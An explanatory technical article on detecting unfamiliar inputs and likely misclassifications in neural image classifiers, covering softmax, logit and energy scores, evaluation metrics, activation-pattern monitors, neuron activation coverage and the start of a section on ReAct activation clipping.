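# Out-of-distribution and misclassification detection in neural classifiers: neuron activations, outlier training and flawed comparisons

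## Unfamiliar inputs, wrong predictions and how detectors are scored

A neural classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers build one by feeding labelled examples to a network of simple numerical units, called neurons, and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them until the output mostly matches the labels. The finished classifier returns one of its classes for any input. A network trained on ten kinds of object will label a page of text or random static as one of the ten, and it will also mislabel some ordinary pictures of those objects.

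Two lines of research try to flag such cases. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection decides whether an input is unlike the training data. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, decides whether the classifier's answer to an ordinary, in-distribution (ID) input is likely wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the practical stakes with a diagnostic system facing a disease missing from its training data and a self-driving car that should hand control to a person in an unknown scene. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the closed-world assumption, where designers build and test a model as though every future input will come from the same source as the training set.

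Nearly all detectors compute a confidence score, a number meant to be high when the classifier's answer can be trusted, and flag the input if the score falls below a threshold. Some compute the score from the classifier's final outputs, and others from its internal neurons. Some detectors retrain the classifier on outlier images, while post-hoc methods use a trained classifier without changing it.

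### From image to probabilities

An image enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In later layers, the activations depend less on single pixels and more on patterns that help distinguish the classes. The last layer of neurons before the class scores is the penultimate layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it has 2,048 activations.

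From these activations the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. If h is the list of penultimate activations, the logit of class k is

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where wₖ is a list of weights, one per activation, and bₖ is a constant. An activation with a large positive weight for "beagle" counts as evidence for a beagle, and one with a negative weight counts against it.

Logits can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For n classes,

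pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Suppose a classifier's only classes are beagle, foxhound and tractor, and an image produces the logits 8, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 99.66%, 0.25% and 0.09%, and the classifier predicts "beagle".

The answer is always a known class because the softmax probabilities add up to 100% over the classes on the list, which leaves no share for "none of these". The top class gets at least 1/n. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so an image with logits 3, −3 and −4 gets the same probabilities as the one above, although the evidence for every class is five points weaker.

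A classifier seldom spreads its probability evenly over the classes when an input fits none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the fast-growing exponential function, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

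### Familiar or not, right or not

Whether an input is familiar and whether the answer is right are separate questions, and all four combinations occur. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears, which serves well here:

- Familiar and right: a bear of a kind that appeared in training, labelled "bear".
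- Familiar and wrong: an ape of a kind that appeared in training, labelled "bear", perhaps because the picture shows too little of the animal.
- Unfamiliar and wrong: a meerkat, labelled "ape". Either available answer would be wrong.
- Unfamiliar and right: an ape of a breed absent from the training set, labelled "ape".

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would pass the mislabelled ape, since the picture is not unusual. A detector could also catch every misclassified ID input and still handle the meerkat badly, because the meerkat is not an ID input. One score may serve both purposes, but it doesn't have to. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) bases the decision on two scores, one for familiarity and one for correctness, each with its own threshold.

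The unseen breed of ape is an awkward case because "unlike the training data" has more than one meaning. Under a new-class shift, the input belongs to a class the classifier was not trained on, so the classifier cannot label it correctly. Under a covariate shift, the input looks different, but its correct label is still one of the trained classes, so the classifier can still be right. Examples include a blurred photograph, a drawing in place of a photograph, and a scan from a different hospital's machine. Jaeger and colleagues also count unseen breeds as covariate shift.

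Most OOD benchmarks test only new classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large standardised comparison of detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) formally define a distribution as OOD if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. Their example is a picture of a car given to a classifier of animals. They treat a blurred dog as in-distribution, since "dog" is still the correct answer. They also run a "full-spectrum" test that adds such images to the in-distribution set, and a detector must accept them while still rejecting new classes. The added images come from three collections, one with corruptions such as blur, one with changes of artistic style and one that resamples the original classes.

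New-class inputs can also be near-OOD, closely resembling the training data, or far-OOD, plainly differing from it. For the ape-and-bear classifier, a meerkat is near and a photograph of a house number is far. Yang and colleagues' near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in what the images show, while their far-OOD sets also differ in general look. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the near-OOD sets were typeface letters and small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the far-OOD sets were textures, scenes and colour photographs of objects. Such judgements are harder to make for ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, because its 1,000 classes are so varied. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped its outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" in their benchmark effectively means "hard to detect".

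### Three scores from the same logits

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the class the classifier names:

MSP = max(p₁, …, pₙ)

Another is the maximum logit, which skips the softmax step:

maximum logit = max(z₁, …, zₙ)

The energy score combines all the logits:

energy score = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Because the largest exponential dominates the sum, the energy score behaves like a smoothed maximum. It is never below the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than log n, about 2.3 for ten classes. The name comes from physics, as does a sign convention that can confuse readers. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy with a minus sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy, and then use negative energy as their score. Other papers, including *Leveraging Intermediate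 Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), keep the minus sign and treat high energy as a sign of an outlier. In the form given above, a higher score means a more familiar input.

Three sets of logits from the beagle, foxhound and tractor classifier show how the scores part ways.

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% | 8 | 8.00 |
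| 3, −3, −4 | 99.7% | 3 | 3.00 |
| 8, 8, 1 | 50.0% | 8 | 8.69 |

MSP cannot separate the top two rows, while the other scores put them five points apart. A clear photograph of a hound might produce the bottom row if the two breeds look alike. MSP fails as a test of familiarity here because it ranks the hound far below the weakly supported image in the middle row. However, its score of 50% is a useful warning that "beagle" may be the wrong breed.

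When a data set has hundreds of classes, many of them similar, a familiar image often gets a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) because the classifier splits the probability among several similar classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed the maximum logit as a score in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.

Liu and colleagues make this criticism algebraically. The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both quantities tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a photograph from the classifier's own test set and an image of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds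 that the average logit is often similar for the two kinds of input, but familiar inputs have a higher peak, while outliers have flatter logits with higher values for the classes not predicted.

### Grading a detector

To score a detector, researchers must decide which inputs it should accept. In OOD detection, it should accept every ID input, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly, and reject OOD inputs. In misclassification detection, all the inputs are ID, and the detector should accept those the classifier labels correctly and reject the rest.

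Accuracy is a poor way to score a detector. If 98% of a classifier's answers are right, a detector that never flags anything is also right 98% of the time. The usual replacement is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of good cases accepted against the share of bad cases accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

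FPR95 is the share of bad cases accepted at the single threshold that accepts 95% of the good cases. Lower is better. A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), MSP separated images of a classifier's ten familiar classes from cropped images of other objects with an AUROC of 95.3%, but it accepted 34.7% of the outliers at the 95% threshold.

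AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, comes from selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed averaging the risk over every possible threshold. A lower AURC is better. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, called AURC the foremost measure for the task.

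Take ten predictions in order of confidence, with the classifier wrong at ranks 4 and 9.

| Rank | Answer | Errors so far | Error rate if accepting down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | right | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | right | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | right | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | wrong | 2 | 0.222 |
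| 10 | right | 2 | 0.200 |

AUROC compares each of the eight right answers with each of the two wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs. Three right answers rank above the error at rank 4, and seven rank above the error at rank 9. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, and AUROC is 0.625. AURC is the average of the ten error rates in the last column, which add up to about 1.307, so AURC is 0.131. FPR95 is a harsh measure on so small a sample. Accepting at least 95% of eight right answers means accepting all eight, and the last of them is at rank 10, so both errors are accepted too and FPR95 is 100%.

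Had both errors sat at the bottom, AUROC would be a perfect 1. AURC would fall to 0.031 and no further, because the classifier still made two mistakes and a threshold low enough to accept everything must let them in. AURC thus grades the classifier and the confidence score together, while AUROC grades only the ranking. (Both have weaknesses as measures of failure detection, which a later section takes up.)

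Geifman and colleagues plotted the full curve for a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using MSP as the score. The classifier was wrong about 29% of the time when it answered every input and about 6% of the time when it answered only the half it was more confident about. With a perfect confidence score, the error rate would have fallen to zero at 71% coverage.

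Liang and colleagues call ID inputs the "positive" class, while Zhang and colleagues use that name for OOD inputs. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, but it changes what FPR95 measures. When outliers are the positives, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects while catching 95% of the outliers. Here FPR95 always means the share of bad cases accepted.

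### The 2016 baseline and its first rivals

MSP predates Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper. Geifman and colleagues trace its use with neural networks to work from 1995. The 2016 paper contributed a common set of tests, covering both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, for comparing other methods with MSP. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

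MSP detected misclassified images with an AUROC of 97% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 93% on the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The classifiers' error rates on those sets were 1.7%, 5.0% and 20.7%, so detection was worst where errors were most common. MSP also distinguished test images from unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 95% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for the CIFAR-100 classifier. When they were typeface characters, it was 85% for the MNIST classifier.

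The raw probabilities were misleadingly high throughout if read as the chance of being right. The digit classifier's MSP averaged 86% on its wrong answers and 92% on the typeface characters. MSP still worked for detection because correct answers to familiar inputs tended to score even higher.

Results outside vision were more mixed. For a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the AUROC for finding errors was 82%. For a program that labelled parts of speech and was trained on newspaper text, the AUROC for distinguishing weblogs from newspapers was only 61%, though the authors remark that the two are unusually close. The authors also improved on MSP by attaching a second network to the digit classifier and training it to distinguish clean images from blurred, rotated or noisy ones. This raised the AUROC for detecting typeface characters from 87% to 100%.

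The logit scores' early results were best where MSP had seemed weakest. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where average AUROC was 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised average AUROC across five sorts of outlier from 76.0% to 85.8%. But three of the five were artificial noise or computer-generated blobs, and on photographs of unseen kinds of scene AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. Liu and colleagues reported that the energy score cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on images of textures.

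Zhang and colleagues later tested all three scores under the same protocol. The figures below are AUROC in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of the 1,000-class ImageNet-1K.

| Familiar data | Outliers | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
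| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.0 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.5 |

The logit scores help mainly on far-OOD images when there are many classes, where they lead by about four points. On near-OOD images, no score leads by as much as one point, and MSP is ahead on two of the three data sets. Far-OOD images are not always easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, where the grouping follows the content of the images, MSP reached 80.3% on the near-OOD sets and only 77.8% on the far ones. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, all three scores rank a random outlier above a random familiar image about one time in four.

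## Checking neurons against a record of the training data

The scores described so far use only the classifier's final outputs. An engineer can also record the patterns of neuron activations that the training images produce inside the network, then check whether a new image produces a similar pattern. These detectors differ in how finely they record each neuron's activation and in whether they record neurons together or one at a time. Both choices affect which inputs the detectors miss.

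### Storing on-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed such a record with automated driving in mind. They monitor one layer near the network's output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features. The neurons are ReLU units, which output zero in place of any negative value. Each neuron is recorded as on (1) if its output is above zero and off (0) if it is zero, so a layer of 40 neurons turns each image into a string of 40 ones and zeros.

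After training the classifier, they run the training images through it once more. For each class, they store the set of patterns from images that belong to that class and that the classifier labels correctly. When the classifier assigns a new image to a class, the monitor looks for the image's pattern in that class's set and raises a warning if the pattern is missing.

Requiring an exact match would be strict, because forty neurons allow about 1.1 trillion patterns and a set of handwritten digits like MNIST has only about 6,000 training images per class. The authors therefore add every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons on which they differ.

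Their example has three neurons and one stored pattern, {001}. Letting the first neuron take either value gives {001, 101}. Doing the same for the second gives {001, 011}, and for the third {001, 000}. Their union is {001, 101, 011, 000}, which is every pattern within distance 1. Repeating this gives the set for distance 2, which lacks only 110. At distance 3 the set contains all eight patterns, so the monitor can never raise a warning. To find a useful distance, they increase it step by step on labelled validation images until an image whose pattern is outside the set is also likely to be misclassified.

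They store each set as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart in which each step checks one neuron and branches with the same remaining checks are merged. A lookup checks each neuron at most once, so enlarging the set does not lengthen the worst-case lookup. Letting a neuron take either value is also easy, because the diagram can leave out the check on that neuron.

The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, and many layers are wider than that. For those layers, the method monitors only the neurons with the most influence on the class. Influence is measured by the gradient, which is how much the class's logit changes when the neuron's output changes slightly. In the penultimate layer, the gradient of logit zₖ with respect to activation hᵢ is the weight connecting them, so the method selects the neurons with the largest absolute weights. The other neurons may take any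 value without causing a warning.

### How many errors the monitor catches

The authors tested the monitor on an MNIST digit classifier that misclassified 1.19% of its test images. They report the share of images the monitor flagged and the share of flagged images that were misclassified. They don't report the share of all errors the monitor caught, but it can be calculated from the other figures. At distance 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of images, and 10.70% of those were misclassified. It therefore caught errors on 0.82% of all images, or about 69% of the errors. The table gives the results as counts per 10,000 images, of which 119 were misclassified.

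| Distance allowed | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of all errors caught | Share of correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues draw attention to the bottom row. At distance 2, the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of images, and the classifier is wrong on nearly a third of the images that trigger a warning, about 27 times its overall error rate. However, the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors at this setting.

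The monitoring paper's results table has no comparison with softmax confidence, although the maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no extra computation. As a rough comparison, the counts above imply an AUROC of about 82% if the distance to the nearest stored pattern serves as the confidence score. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MSP reached 97% on the errors of another MNIST classifier. The two networks differ and 119 errors is a small sample, but the gap is large. The monitor could still be useful if it caught errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. The monitoring paper mentions this possibility but includes no measurement of it.

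Their other test used German traffic signs and a classifier with 43 classes and an error rate of 3.27%. They built a monitor only for the stop sign, using the gradient to select a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

| Distance allowed | Images flagged | Share of flagged images with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

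Here the share of errors caught cannot be calculated from the published figures. Multiplying the two percentages in the top row gives 3.33%, which is more than the error rate, so the error rate must refer to a different set of images. All eight percentages fit a pool of 240 images. If that was the pool, the monitor flagged 79 images at distance 0, 8 of them errors, and 11 at distance 3, 6 of them errors. Increasing the distance from 0 to 3 would then have cut false alarms from 71 to 5 while catching only two fewer errors, a far better trade-off than on MNIST. But the figure of 54.54% would be based on only eleven images.

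Both tests used ordinary images from the classifier's own task and measured misclassification detection. The authors present the monitor as a check on whether an input resembles the training data, but they report no figures for unfamiliar inputs. They also applied the monitor to a network that picks out the car in front on a motorway, but they give no results for it.

They argue that the monitor offers a certainty that statistical detectors cannot. By construction, a warning always means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within the chosen distance. They expect this guarantee to help with safety certification. However, a warning doesn't establish whether the prediction is wrong. At distance 0 on MNIST, the network had classified the image correctly in 684 of the 766 cases that triggered a warning.

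### Allowing for small changes and larger networks

Such monitors raised too many false alarms when deployed on a laboratory race track. The network picked waypoints for a vehicle from camera images, and tiny changes in daylight could produce an activation pattern missing from the record. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) responded by working out in advance which patterns small changes could cause.

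The method allows every pixel in a training image to shift by up to a fixed amount. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest possible value of each monitored neuron. A neuron counts as on if this whole range lies above the threshold and off if it lies below. If the range crosses the threshold, the record allows either value. A pattern such as 1––0, with two undecided neurons, therefore stands for four patterns. This guarantees that a new image will not cause a warning if every pixel is within the fixed amount of the corresponding pixel in a training image. The calculation can also start from an intermediate layer instead of the pixels.

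On the track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice at roughly the same rate, but doesn't give the rates. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but also hardly any warnings.

In the same paper, the record can use two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of output. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four increasing ranges, moving from the second range to the third changes two bits, but moving from the first to the third changes only one.

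Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, considered the 2018 monitor too inefficient for modern networks. They dropped the decision diagrams and stored the patterns as plain lists, which a graphics processor can quickly compare with a new pattern. Their score is the Hamming distance from the new pattern to the nearest stored one. According to their conference slides, they keep a separate collection for each layer and each class.

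They also extended the idea to convolutional layers, which make up most of an image classifier. A convolutional layer outputs many channels, and each channel is a grid showing how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. Recording every position would make the patterns enormous, so they kept only the largest value in each channel. They then used a percentile as the cut-off, setting weaker channels to 0 and stronger ones to 1. No single layer worked best everywhere, so they chose several using a set of validation outliers, then combined the layers by voting or by adding up their distances.

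The test used seven image collections in 308 combinations. Each combination used one collection for the familiar images, another for the outliers in tuning and a third for the outliers in grading. The table shows average AUROC in percent for two common network designs. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the activations lie from the average for the nearest class, accounting for which neurons tend to vary together. ODIN, from Liang and colleagues' 2017 paper, softens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters the image before scoring it.

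| Detector | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary patterns | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4 | 84.6 |
| ODIN | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Energy score | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| MSP | 76.2 | 76.2 |

The lead is clear on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 it is less than a tenth of a point over ODIN, and the authors had picked the best of several versions of their detector on these same tests. Despite the higher averages, binary patterns did worse than ODIN when CIFAR-10 supplied the familiar images. Their best AUROC was about 84% on VGG-16 and 85% on ResNet-50, while ODIN reached about 92% on both. The method is fast enough for live use, at 8 to 15 milliseconds per image on an older graphics card, compared with 3 to 8 for the energy score.

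### Neuron activation coverage

An on-off record treats a barely active neuron the same as one at an extreme value. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that proposed the energy score, keep more detail in *Neuron Activation Coverage*. Their method, NAC, is based on an idea from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run because untested code may hide bugs. Similarly, a neuron state that the training images rarely produced may lead to mistakes.

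NAC first computes a state for each neuron. The state combines the neuron's output with a gradient, which measures how strongly a small increase in that output would push the classifier's probabilities away from an even spread over the classes. For neuron i with output hᵢ and gradient gᵢ,

stateᵢ = σ(α · hᵢ · gᵢ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α controls how steeply it does so. In the penultimate layer of a classifier with n classes, the gradient has a simple form:

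gᵢ = w₁ᵢ(p₁ − 1/n) + w₂ᵢ(p₂ − 1/n) + … + wₙᵢ(pₙ − 1/n)

Here wₖᵢ is the neuron's weight for class k and pₖ is the probability of that class. The earlier classifier gave beagle, foxhound and tractor probabilities of 99.66%, 0.25% and 0.09%. A neuron with weights 1, 0 and −1 for these classes has a gradient of about 1.0. If its output is 2, the product of output and gradient is about 2, and with α set to 1 the state is 0.88. If the classifier had given all three classes equal probability, the gradient would be zero and the state 0.5, whatever the neuron's output. The state therefore already reflects the classifier's confidence as well as the neuron's activity.

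The next step is to estimate how common each state is. NAC runs a sample of training images through the network and builds a histogram for each neuron, dividing the range of states into bins and counting the images in each. For a new image, it finds the bin containing the neuron's state and computes

coverage = min(images in the bin / images required for full coverage, 1)

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 training images. For the last part of the network, they used 50 bins and required 50 images in a bin for full coverage, so a bin with 120 images scores 1, a bin with 10 scores 0.2 and an empty bin scores 0. The cap at 1 stops a very common state, which may come from many near-identical training images, from outweighing other normal states. The final score is the average coverage over all neurons in each layer, summed across layers. A low total marks the image as unfamiliar.

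The state works much better with all three of its parts than with any one or two. On ImageNet, using one layer, AUROC was 89.4% with the neuron outputs alone, 81.0% with the classifier's confidence alone and 64.1% with the neurons' influence on the logits alone. No pair reached 90%, while all three together gave 94.6%.

Building the record for ResNet-50 on ImageNet took between 5 and 8 seconds, compared with over 1,000 seconds for two leading rival methods. But NAC needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-10, raising α from 100 to 1,000 reduced AUROC from 93.2% to 54.7%, which is close to guessing, yet the authors use an α of 3,000 for the last layer of their ImageNet ResNet-50. Each layer has three settings (α, the number of bins and the requirement for full coverage), so four layers have twelve. The authors chose them using validation outliers.

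### Strong averages and one weak result

NAC had the best average among 22 detectors on far-OOD outliers for both CIFAR collections. On CIFAR-10 it accepted 18.3% of outliers at the 95% threshold, compared with 24.3% for the next best method. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40.1% and 50.7%.

The table compares its AUROC with that of KNN, a detector that measures the distance between an image's full list of penultimate-layer activations and those of the most similar training images.

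| Outliers | CIFAR-10, NAC | CIFAR-10, KNN | CIFAR-100, NAC | CIFAR-100, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.86 | 94.26 | 93.15 | 82.36 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.05 | 92.67 | 92.40 | 84.15 |
| Textures | 95.64 | 93.16 | 89.32 | 83.66 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 91.85 | 91.77 | 73.05 | 79.43 |
| Average | 94.60 | 92.96 | 86.98 | 82.40 |

The exception is CIFAR-100 against the scene photographs of Places365. NAC scored 73.05%, lower than nine of the twelve other methods in the paper's main table. The best of them, a variant of the Mahalanobis method, scored 83.40%. At the 95% threshold, NAC accepted almost three-quarters of the scenes.

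Liu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which labels only 77.25% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. They suggest that a poorly trained network has unstable neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because their ImageNet classifier is slightly less accurate, at 76.18%, and NAC averages 95.3% there. Other detectors also did much better than NAC on the scenes with the same CIFAR-100 classifier.

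The results for separate layers offer a better clue to why NAC fails on scenes. A ResNet has four successive groups of layers. On CIFAR-10, the last group alone gave NAC an average AUROC of 93.2%. On CIFAR-100 it gave only 58.4%, and adding the group before it raised the figure to 85.3%. Most of NAC's success on CIFAR-100 therefore depends on earlier layers. The NAC paper cites research that links early layers to image style and late layers to content. Digits, house numbers and textures look unlike the CIFAR-100 photographs, while scenes are photographs too. NAC may be detecting mostly a difference in style, which would explain why it fails on scenes. The paper does not test this explanation.

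*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that the last layers may carry so little information because there are too few training images per class for the penultimate activations to become distinctive. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. In the paper's tests, every detector was much worse at spotting MNIST digits with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10, even though neither dataset contains digits. NAC's 93% on those digits fits this explanation, since it shows that the missing information is still available earlier in the network.

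On ImageNet, NAC's lead depends on averaging over two network designs, and its main advantage is that it works on both. With ResNet-50, its average AUROC was 95.3%, slightly behind the 95.7% of ASH, a method that prunes and rescales activations. With a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, NAC scored 93.2%, the next best method in the main table scored 92.8%, and ASH fell to about 52%.

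### Harder outliers and later tests

The main results all use far-OOD images. Liu and colleagues report near-OOD results only for CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet as the outliers. NAC's average AUROC was 90.88%, compared with 90.64% for KNN and 88.03% for MSP. Its lead over KNN is about as large as the variation between training runs. The difference is clearer at the 95% threshold, where NAC accepted 30.8% of the outliers and KNN accepted 34.0%.

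*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 earlier ones on near-OOD and far-OOD images, but not with NAC.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, applying 21 detectors, including NAC, to eight classifiers. The outliers are 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set. Each had an ImageNet label, but expert annotators established that it showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish of an unlisted species labelled as an electric ray. These images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot succeed by detecting a difference in source or style.

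NAC had the lowest FPR95 on one of the eight classifiers, a transformer called SwinV2-B, where it still accepted 73.3% of the outliers. It did not have the best AUROC on any of the eight. Each FPR95 figure comes from a sample of 655 images and is uncertain by up to about four points in either direction, so a narrow lead means little. The authors also tested their most accurate classifier on 14 other outlier sets. NAC had the lowest FPR95 on one of these, a collection of 50,000 images called IN1k-OOD, where it accepted 48.2% of the outliers.

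In the original paper on patterns, Cheng and colleagues' 2018 figures cover only wrong answers to familiar images. Liu and colleagues tested coverage as a way to detect unfamiliar images, and their tests do not show whether low coverage can also identify familiar images that a classifier has mislabeled.

### Unusual values and unusual combinations

An on-off pattern records which combination of neurons is active, but not how active each one is. NAC records activity levels in a separate histogram for each neuron, so it loses information about which levels occur together.

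Suppose a record covers two neurons, A and B. For every training image, exactly one of them is on, with an output between 1 and 2. The stored patterns are 10 and 01. For simplicity, the last column uses a histogram of plain outputs, without NAC's gradient.

| New image | Patterns, distance 0 | Patterns, distance 1 | Separate histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1.5, B = 0 | normal | normal | normal |
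| A = 20, B = 0 | normal | normal | unusual |
| A = 1.5, B = 1.5 | unusual | normal | normal |

In the second row, an output of 20 is far outside anything in training, but the pattern is still 10. The histogram for A has an empty bin there, so coverage drops. In the third row, each neuron has an ordinary value and only the combination is new, so separate histograms cannot detect it. The pattern record can detect it at distance 0, but enlarging the set to distance 1 adds both 11 and 00, and the record can then no longer detect anything. The effect is less drastic in a real layer because there are many more patterns, but the trade-off is the same.

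The example slightly exaggerates NAC's inability to detect odd combinations of neuron activations. The gradient depends on the classifier's probabilities, which depend on all the neurons, so an odd combination can shift the individual states. NAC also averages over hundreds of neurons, so one neuron at an extreme value barely changes the score, and many must be unusual at once before the image stands out.

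The 2018 monitor also differs from NAC in comparing an image only with training images of the predicted class. NAC pools all classes in one histogram, so an image classified as a beagle can have neuron states that are common only among tractors and still receive full coverage, except where the gradient happens to separate the two.

Cheng and colleagues' tutorial illustrates the problem of combinations with two neurons whose values rise and fall together, so that the training images form a slanted ellipse on a graph. A new image can fall outside the ellipse while both values stay within their usual ranges. The Mahalanobis method can detect such an image because it measures distance relative to the ellipse's shape. Another remedy builds on a simple range monitor, which records each neuron's lowest and highest values and so defines a box. Similar training images are grouped and each group gets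 its own box, which leaves the empty regions between groups outside the record.

The benchmark results give only mixed support to the idea that combinations matter most for the harder outliers. KNN and the best Mahalanobis variant, which compare whole lists of activations, do worse than NAC on digits and textures for CIFAR-100 but better on scenes, where two other Mahalanobis variants do worse than NAC. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that some variant of the Mahalanobis method had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers. These methods also differ from NAC in other ways, including which layers they use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combinations. Even the best of them accepted 64.4% of the outliers.

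## Clipping and rescaling neuron activations

The detectors in the previous section compare an image's neuron activations with a record of the training data. Other detectors change some of the activations in the penultimate layer, pass the result through the classifier's last layer as usual and compute the energy score from the new logits. The change is meant to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

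### Capping the largest activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) plotted the penultimate-layer activations of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On familiar images, the average activation was nearly the same for every neuron. On photographs of plant and animal species from iNaturalist, the averages varied much more, and some were very high. A few neurons with such high activations can raise the logits enough to give an unfamiliar image a high energy score.

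Their method, ReAct (short for rectified activations), caps every penultimate activation at a fixed level c:

capped hᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

In a classifier with four neurons in its penultimate layer, a single class and every weight equal to 1, the logit is the sum of the activations. The energy score equals the logit because there is only one class.

| Image | Activations | Score | Score with a cap of 0.8 |
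|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
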